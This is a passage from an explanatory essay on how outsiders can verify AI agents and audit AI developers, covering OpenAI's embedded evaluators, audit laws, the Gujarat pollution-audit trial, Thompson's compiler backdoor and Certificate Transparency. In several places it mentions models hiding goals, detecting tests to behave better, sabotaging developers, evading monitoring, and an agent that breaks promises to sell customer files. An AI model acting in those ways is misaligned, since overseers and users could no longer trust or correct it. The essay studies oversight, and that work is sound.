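| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model through rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
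| **Transluce** | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests and results, safety documents, some researchers |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training, to help correct faults | Internal models and systems |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

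Transluce has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. OpenAI pays for computing and provides the equipment, but pays neither Transluce nor its staff. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

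Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. The public therefore depends on that committee to act on anything Transluce finds in those internal models.

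Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can have supporting evidence removed from Apollo's reports on similar terms, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo found no sign of sabotage but be unable to check how it reached that view.

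Apollo's access to staff is more restricted. It can speak to employees OpenAI has approved, but has to involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

### The dispute over access

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects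 that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI told WXPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These are reasonable features for a first trial, but they give evaluators less access than Altman described. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

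OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but warns that they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

All three former employees argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, an employee who isn't sure what the rules allow now has a strong reason to say little. An approved list strengthens that reason, because the company knows exactly whom the evaluators have met.

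### Four levels of assurance

An outside examination of an AI company can mean a few weeks of tests or years of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such examinations. The paper's many contributors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, so some of the organisations that now evaluate OpenAI helped to write the scale.

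| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from outside, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training records, company decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
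| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | All models and training data, any decision, all relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it reported them honestly. They also check that customers are getting the model they examined. These two levels can reveal mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to expose deliberate deception. AAL-4 is meant to withstand such deception with the help of hardware attestation and cryptographic records, but Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible in January 2026.

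They very tentatively estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Customers could share the cost, as with reviewed contract templates. If 10,000 customers split the cost of a $1 million audit of the model behind their agents, each would pay $100.

Brundage and colleagues wrote before the embedded evaluations began, so where those evaluations fall on the scale is a matter of judgement. The Hugging Face investigation lasted six days, less than a typical AAL-1 audit. The investigators had deeper access than is usual at AAL-1, including raw transcripts and nine of OpenAI's researchers, but they examined one incident and often had to rely on OpenAI's statements. The three-week study of monitoring lasted about as long as an AAL-1 audit, but its researchers could read internal code, which gave them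 some of the access of AAL-2.

Apollo comes closest to AAL-2 among OpenAI's new evaluators. It has four months and access to material that includes training data and unreleased models. But it lacks the company-wide access that AAL-2 requires, such as interviews across departments and records of how managers make decisions. Transluce, which has six weeks, is closer to AAL-1, with some deeper access to documents and transcripts. METR will examine one training run in depth but will learn little about the rest of the company from it. Goodfire is harder to classify because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve the models.

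thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's planned follow-up in 2027 should come closer, since it will look at how test results influence decisions to release a model.

The access that Anthropic has promised Accenture would resemble AAL-3 in some respects, because evaluators could follow training and decisions as they happen. But AAL-3 also requires the authority to examine anything and funding from someone other than the audited company. Anthropic pays Accenture, so the arrangement falls short of AAL-3 regardless of what Accenture gets to see. Even AAL-2 requires published terms and auditors who don't depend too heavily on one client. Nobody can soundly assign the arrangement a level until Accenture reports on what it could examine.

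### From a developer to one agent's promise

Suppose the bookkeeping company builds its agent on an OpenAI model, and Apollo reports that it found no sign of the model working against its developers. The owner has learned something about the model, but Apollo hasn't examined the bookkeeping company or the promise its agent made to her. She would need several more pieces of evidence to connect Apollo's report to what happens to her files.

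Apollo's finding would have to apply to the exact version of the model behind her agent, which OpenAI could identify with a published fingerprint. A proof of inference or an attestation would then have to show that the bookkeeping company runs that version. Somebody else would have to inspect the company's instructions to the agent, the agent's tools and its stored notes, because OpenAI's evaluators don't see them.

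The evaluators would also have to test whether the model breaks promises to outsiders when its operator orders it to or a stranger offers money, because that is what the owner needs to know. Apollo is looking for models that secretly resist their developers. A model that sells customer files because the bookkeeping company told it to isn't resisting OpenAI, so it could pass all of Apollo's tests.

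If she were safe only when all four links held, and each had an independent 95% chance of holding, her confidence would be about 81%. She needs 90.9%, which would require each link to be about 97.6% reliable. She would depend less on this chain if a contract stopped the agent from sending the files to anyone else.

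## Licensed verifiers and audit laws

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and control much of what those evaluators see. A government can instead require audits or decide who may do them. Illinois and California passed laws of this kind in 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further than either.

### A market for verifiers

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a design called regulatory markets. The government sets an outcome, such as a limit on how often AI systems may cause a certain harm. It licenses private companies as regulators, and every developer has to hire one. These companies work out how to test for the outcome and compete on price and method. The government supervises only the licensed companies, and can withdraw their licences if their clients miss the target.

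Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, promotes a similar design, in which the private companies are called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl explains that developers would join voluntarily, in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalise a client and keep its business, but Scholl writes that Fathom's version has no such penalties. An IVO that finds a fault can refuse its certificate, but it may then lose the client's fees, which gives it a reason to overlook small faults.

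### Compulsory audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

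The auditor mostly checks whether the company has kept its own promises. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how it identifies catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

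The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. Auditors get all the material they reasonably need, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and the state's attorney general also gets only the redacted version.

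A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although other laws, such as fraud laws, may apply.

### California's register of auditors

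California passed two connected laws in September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit. The first regulates anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law, and requires these auditors to register with a state agency from 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the law's text and earlier drafts.

Registered auditors can't audit their own work or accept a client if another relationship would impair their independence. Nobody can work on an audit of matters they were responsible for at the client within the past 12 months, or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. A reasonable fee from the client does not count as a conflict.

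The auditor gives its report to the client, which doesn't have to publish it. The report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in the evidence. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them.

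The second law, SB 813, lets the agency designate auditors with proven expertise as IVOs. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls this a voluntary framework. Fathom was the source of the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), but little of Fathom's bargain survived. The legal protection shrank over successive drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). At first, a certificate would have been a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. In the next version, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

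Legislators also dropped a plan for a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, which appeared in a version of the bill analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the final law, the agency sets criteria for the verifiers, and each applicant proposes its own tests and measures. Verifiers must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they need not report what their audits found.

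### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. It would require annual compliance audits much like those in Illinois. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The bill's lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

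The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough and whether the developer follows them. Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model that will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. A verifier who puts the chance at 3% would fail the same model, and there is no established method for determining which estimate is right.

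The IVO would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't get it softened before officials saw it. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report this. It would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model.

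An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. But victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Its main incentive to be honest would therefore have to be the threat of losing its licence.

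The bill would also override state audit requirements, including those in the Illinois law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it was still pending in early September.

### Competing for clients

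Scholl objects that verifiers who compete for clients will compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the packages. The government had certified these agencies, as it would certify IVOs. If an agency's staff refused a package the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that kept its standards high lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the agencies' survival.

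The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a related conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients left. A bad auditor can therefore lose clients when its reputation suffers, but Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The auditors of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed, paid a fine of only $745,000.

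A company can benefit from shopping around for a favourable audit even if every auditor is honest. The small-firm owner's honest verifier passes 10% of dishonest agents. Suppose a dishonest company tries five such auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and shows her only a favourable report. It will obtain at least one pass 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If honest companies also try up to five times, nearly all of them will pass. After seeing a pass, she would then be 90.7% confident that the agent will keep its promise, just under the 90.9% she needs. California's laws permit this selective reporting because they don't require companies to disclose unfavourable reports. Illinois makes it harder by requiring developers to publish the report whatever it contains.

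### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an annual audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative together with the state's pollution regulator. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For two years, about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

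- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came to it by random assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.

In the second year, auditors under the new rules also earned more if their readings were accurate. The team took its own measurements at plants under the old rules too, to check how truthful the ordinary audits were.

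Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% did. So they passed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, a false-pass rate of at least 88%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as acceptable. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Because the team introduced the main changes together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

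If the same reforms cut the false-pass rate of a bought verifier by 80%, from 60% to 12%, a pass would raise the owner's confidence to 96.9%. A 40% cut would be enough to bring the rate to 36%, below the 38% at which she breaks even.

### Where AI differs from smoke

Two engineers who put a probe in the same chimney should get similar readings, but auditors of AI models have no comparable instrument. Even an honest auditor can miss a problem, as one of four teams did when it failed to find the hidden goal in Anthropic's auditing game. If a re-check finds something that the first auditor missed, the first auditor may have been corrupt or just unlucky.

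Suppose honest auditors find a certain kind of flaw half the time, and a corrupt auditor never reports it. If equally skilled auditors re-checked the flawed models, they would contradict the honest auditors in 25% of cases and the corrupt one in 50%. A regulator would need many audits to tell them apart. Those would accumulate slowly, because only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants.

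Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who can do the same work, but AI evaluators are scarce and specialised. Unlike a chimney, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better, and its developer may not know how to remove a flaw that an honest audit has found. The Gujarat trial is therefore weak evidence that similar rules would make AI models safer.

It is better evidence for compliance audits. Records show whether a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model, or reported an incident within the 72 hours that Illinois allows. A second auditor could check the same documents and should reach the same answer.

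### Testing the laws against the trial

None of the laws includes all three features of the Gujarat trial.

| | Random assignment | Central payment | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer pays | None required |
| **California AB 1405 and SB 813** | No, the client chooses | No, the client may pay | None required, but the agency can investigate complaints |
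| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | No, the developer chooses a licensed IVO | None required | Officials can order a new assessment, but there is no random sample |

Illinois requires the audits that would be easiest to re-check but doesn't provide for re-checks. The FRONTIER Act provides for re-checks, but mainly of judgements about whether safeguards are adequate, on which two honest verifiers could easily disagree. Under the Act, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and collect information on where IVOs get their money.

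Supporters of licensing answer that a verifier would have more to lose than a rating agency did. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants verifiers to compete while remaining accountable for real-world outcomes. He argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write fixed rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likewise praises the bill for licensing organisations to judge developers' safeguards instead of putting technical standards into law.

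The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if lenient verifiers are likely enough to get caught. Suppose leniency brings in an extra $10 million a year, and the licence is worth $100 million. If the chance of losing it is 2% a year, the expected annual loss is only $2 million, and leniency is still profitable. The chance would have to exceed 10% to make leniency unprofitable. Catastrophes are too rare to expose lenient verifiers that often, so officials would have to find them through re-checks. The FRONTIER Act would allow these re-checks but not require them.

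Paying assessors from a central fund may be the easiest feature to add. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 levels. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to leave each company after a set period. Companies could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract, although they might still influence whoever ran the fund.

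Scholl thinks assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat suggests a partial answer, because it gave auditors a reason to do better work without pleasing the plants. A fund could similarly give more work to assessors who find flaws that others miss. The fund would first need cases with known answers, such as models with planted flaws, to measure how many flaws each assessor finds.

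### What a certificate would tell the owner

Suppose the bookkeeping agent runs on a model whose developer has a clean audit report under Illinois law. The report concerns catastrophes, for which the law's threshold is $1 billion, while a leak would cost the owner $100,000. An auditor could correctly approve the developer without checking whether the model sells customer files. The audit also doesn't cover the bookkeeping company.

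The report covers the developer's compliance and does not certify a particular version of the model. The developer can release a new model before the next audit as long as it publishes its own account of the risks. With yearly audits and 30 days to publish each report, the latest public one could be about 13 months old. The FRONTIER Act would require reports at least twice a year, with a supplement if a favourable finding stopped being valid, but they too would concern catastrophic risks.

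A California IVO could be more useful to her because SB 813 isn't limited to the largest developers, so the bookkeeping company could hire one to examine the agent itself. The certificate would help her only if it gave the model's fingerprint, identified the agent's instructions and tools, and stated which promise the IVO tested and which changes would end the approval. Signed hardware reports could then show whether the company was still running that version. California requires the IVO's report to state its scope and limits, but not all of these details.

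She should therefore ask for the full report and any others the company has commissioned. From 2029 she can look up the auditor in the state's register, but registration is not an endorsement, and the agency doesn't have to publish complaints. An AI agent dealing with the same company would find the same entry and depend on the same auditor. If the IVO examined the company's own agent in March and the company replaced the model in June, neither she nor the other agent would have a current certificate when the files were due for deletion in December.

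## Who checks the checkers

The owner can look up who an auditor is in a state register, but the agency that keeps the register doesn't repeat the audits, and she can't check the agency either. Every form of verification has this problem, because each added verifier must itself be checked. Nobody has found a way to end this regress, but there are ways to make a verifier's corruption harder to hide.

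### A flaw that leaves no trace in the code

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), explains why a program may not be safe to rely on even if its source code is public and many people have read it.

Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that a processor runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the old version to translate the new one. A compiler can therefore pass on things that no longer appear in its source. Thompson wanted his compiler to translate "\v" as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. He wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the result. He could then replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already translated that as 11. Every later version got the number from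 the one before.

The same trick can pass on an attack:

1. Thompson added a rule to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it would make that program accept an extra password known to him.
2. He added another rule. Whenever the compiler translated a compiler, it would insert both rules.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
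4. He deleted both rules from the source.

Someone who then read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, and recompiling the compiler from its clean source would put both rules back. Thompson concluded that "No amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you from using untrusted ...". He could have put the flaw in another tool that handles programs, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect.

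Accounts differ on whether anybody caught Thompson's compiler attack. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody detected it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes on Thompson's lecture, a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

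The attack matters to the owner because some of the checks on her bookkeeping agent depend on compilers. A customer can compile an enclave's public program herself and compare its fingerprint with the attested one. If her compiler and the company's contain the same hidden rule, the fingerprints will match even though the program is corrupt. An AI agent that reads source code faster than any person would still miss the flaw, because it isn't in the source.

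### Comparing the work of unrelated tools

David Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a defence that Henry Spencer had suggested in 1998. It uses a second compiler that has nothing to do with the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler, and confirm that the result is identical to the suspect compiler. A corrupt compiler can pass this step, which only shows that the compiler gives repeatable results.
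2. Compile the same source with the unrelated compiler. The result will differ from the suspect compiler bit by bit, since two compilers rarely translate a program the same way, but it should behave as the source prescribes.
3. Use the program from step 2 to compile the same source once more.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden rule, it and the program from step 2 are translations of the same source, so they should do the same thing with any input, and the files in step 4 should match. If it does have a hidden rule, the file from step 3 will lack it, because the suspect compiler took no part in steps 2 and 3. To get past this test, an attacker would also have to corrupt the unrelated compiler so that it recognised this source and led to exactly the same hidden rule.

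The unrelated compiler can be slow, run on a different kind of processor and even contain hidden rules of its own, as long as they don't affect this result. Wheeler recommends a compiler by different authors, preferably one written long before the suspect compiler, because its authors could hardly have planted a rule about a program that didn't exist yet.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with GCC, a widely used compiler, as the unrelated compiler. The first comparison failed, although there was no attack. After much searching, he traced the differences to a bug in the handling of certain numbers and to two unused bytes that the compiler never set. After he corrected both, the files matched exactly. So a mismatch can occur without an attack, and somebody has to find the cause.

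A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. The source could still contain a visible flaw, but reading it is again a useful way to check the binary. Wheeler compares the result to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because further tests with other compilers can strengthen it without making it certain. He also notes that the method is hard to apply to processors because it would require a way to establish that two chips are equal.

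The method suits the ordinary programs that surround a language model, such as a proof checker or the wrapper in an enclave, but it would be less useful for the model itself. Somebody could repeat the model's training on unrelated hardware, with the same data and random numbers, and compare fingerprints of the resulting weights. This would cost as much as the original training and require software that makes different hardware produce identical results. A match would rule out secret changes to the weights. It would not settle the hardest question, which is what the model will do, because an expert cannot learn that by reading the training data and procedure.

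### Making false certificates visible

Institutions that vouch for others can also be corrupted. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's website. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements. Ben Laurie explains in *Certificate Transparency* that there were several hundred authorities, any of which could vouch for any website. Having more verifiers made this system weaker, because an attacker needed to corrupt only one. If 300 authorities each had an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one would be is about 26%.

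In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one for google.com to intercept the connections of users in Iran. According to Laurie, DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month, and it had no complete record of the false certificates. When browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, its honest customers suffered too. The Dutch government used a DigiNotar certificate for its own services, so for a time people in the Netherlands couldn't buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the attack on Google's users.

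Laurie and his colleagues at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each certificate to a log, whose operator signs a promise to include it within a set time. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without such promises. The log is a hash tree, so anyone can check that it contains a certificate and that today's version still includes everything in yesterday's. An operator could still show browsers one version of the log and website owners another. The people and programs that use the log can catch this only by comparing the versions they have seen.

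Certificate logging changed the aim from preventing false certificates to detecting them. The log's operators don't judge whether a certificate is genuine, and an authority can still issue a false one. But to use it against a browser that enforces logging, the authority must leave evidence that the website's real owner can find. In 2015 Google found that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017) reports that the investigation uncovered thousands of improper certificates, and that Google's browser Chrome then restricted Symantec's certificates.

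Public logs expose false certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs its own log and sells a service that warns customers of false certificates, but it didn't notice these until outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits, "We failed three times." Its warning system ignored certificates for numerical addresses, it had too many certificates to review by hand, and the alerts were so numerous that it had not turned them on for all its domains. It also misfiled the first two reports from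 outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

A watcher must also be able to recognise a false entry. Google knows which certificates it has requested, so it can spot a false one without investigating. A log of AI audits would be harder to watch, because a report that wrongly clears a model looks the same as one that rightly clears it. The log could still expose other kinds of cheating. If companies had to register every audit before it began, customers could see when a company had hired five auditors but published only one report. They could also check whether the company had shown them the same model fingerprint as everybody else.

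Finally, the watcher has to be able to act in time. Browser makers can block a false certificate within days and limit the damage. But if the bookkeeping agent leaks the customer files, the owner loses $100,000 even if she finds out within the hour. Detection helps her only if the risk of getting caught deters the company or if she can recover her loss.

### What a second verifier adds

Requiring several verifiers to approve the same claim has the opposite effect to letting any one of several hundred authorities vouch for a website. How much it helps depends on whether the verifiers make the same mistakes. If two verifiers each have a false-pass rate f, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the probability that both approve the same false claim is:

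f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

If two verifiers each have a false-pass rate of 10%, each passes 100 out of 1,000 false claims. Both verifiers pass 10 of the same claims (1% of the total) if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and 55 (5.5%) if the correlation is 0.5.

The table shows how this affects the owner, who accepts an agent only if every verifier she hired passes it. As before, 80% of agents are honest, she gains $10,000 from a kept bargain, and each verifier passes 95% of honest agents. The results are averages per offer, before the verifiers' fees. The correlation also applies to mistakes about honest agents.

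| | A broken promise costs $100,000 | A broken promise costs $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **One verifier** | +$5,600 | −$12,400 |
| **Two, independent** | +$7,020 | +$5,220 |
| **Two, correlation of 0.5** | +$6,310 | −$3,590 |

When a broken promise costs $100,000, she can rely on one verifier, and a correlation of 0.5 between the verifiers' false passes halves the value of adding a second. When it costs $1,000,000, she needs both, and she can accept anyone only if the correlation is below about 0.3. If leading models' false passes are as correlated as the errors that Hossain and colleagues measured (0.42), two models wouldn't be enough at $1,000,000, even if they came from different companies.

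Verifiers can also fail together because the same company pays them. Suppose two auditors' independent mistakes would lead both to approve a false claim 1% of the time, but there is also a 5% chance that the company persuades both to approve it. Both would then approve the claim about 6% of the time (5% + 95% × 1%). Hiring more auditors paid by the same company could not bring the rate below 5%. A trial with planted flaws might not reveal the problem, since nobody has a reason to pressure auditors during a trial.

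If a chip maker's signing key leaks, the correlation between failures of its enclaves is close to 1, so ten enclaves from that maker protect the owner against a leak no better than one.

Wheeler's advice to use an old compiler only partly applies to verifier models. If somebody published a verifier's fingerprint before the bookkeeping agent existed, nobody can have trained the verifier to favour that agent. But the agent's developer can keep revising the agent and testing it against the old verifier until it gets past. A compiler's author could do something similar only by finding a flaw in the unrelated compiler that happened to reproduce the hidden rule.

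### Choosing an expert without being one

Most people will never compare compilers or watch a log, so they have to decide which experts to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts can be rational, and that insisting on thinking for oneself can be irrational. A layperson who knows about an expert's training and research may have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons for a claim, but this knowledge adds nothing to the evidence for the claim itself.

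Hardwig showed that scientists depend on each other in the same way. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, so nobody could have done the experiment alone. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a particular number in the paper came about. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the community knows them. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Ben Almassi rejects the premise that laypeople have no evidence. He argues that this avoids Hardwig's paradoxes without denying that experts depend on each other.

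Hardwig writes that asking one expert about another only extends and refines a person's reliance on experts, and that a chain of experts is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. When the claim is that a certain model wrote an answer, the chain can end with a cryptographic proof that anyone can check. But if a bookkeeping agent says it will delete the files in December, the chain currently ends with tests of how the agent behaved in other situations. No expert has better evidence than that, so even a rational owner of the agent can't become certain by deferring to one.

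Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert who is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. These objections matter more to them than to other experts, who can test the argument directly. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, wanted to know how much further a layperson could get. He objected that Hardwig's account makes trust in experts "blind", and asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looked for similar evidence about experts and discussed five kinds:

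- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- whether other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments are much weaker evidence when the expert is a language model. A model can argue fluently for either side, and in experiments with AI debates, rhetoric often persuaded people. An argument still helps if the owner, or a simple program, can check its steps.

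A company can also easily manufacture agreement by running a thousand copies of one model. Goldman held that when experts merely follow each other, having more of them adds nothing. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this is true in general. A calculation with two verifiers shows that a second opinion has some value if it depends only partly on the first, but none if it comes from a copy that always makes the same mistakes.

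Qualifications are weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's. A person who passes an accounting exam can usually do related work that the exam didn't cover, but a model may pass and then fail at something an accountant would find easy. A company can also replace a model overnight, so an earlier result may not apply to the model now in use. If an auditor assesses the model, the owner faces the same problem again in deciding whether to trust the auditor.

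The company that trained a model has commercial interests, and whoever writes the model's instructions has interests too, even though the model itself has no salary or career to protect. The owner can find out who these parties are and who pays them without understanding the model. She can't rule out a hidden goal this way, since even expert auditors have failed to find some hidden goals.

Track records are the best way to check a verifier model. It can judge hundreds of cases with known answers in a day, which no human expert could do. If it makes no mistakes in 300 cases, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 1%, because a verifier with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes in 300 cases only about 5% of the time. Laypeople can understand such a result, but they may need help to judge whether the cases were hard enough. The model also needs a new track record whenever the company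 changes it, and a track record is weak evidence of reliability if the model recognises tests or waits for a case worth cheating on.

An attestation can show that a particular verifier model received the agent's instructions and logs before it gave its verdict. With a human auditor, the owner usually has to take that on trust.

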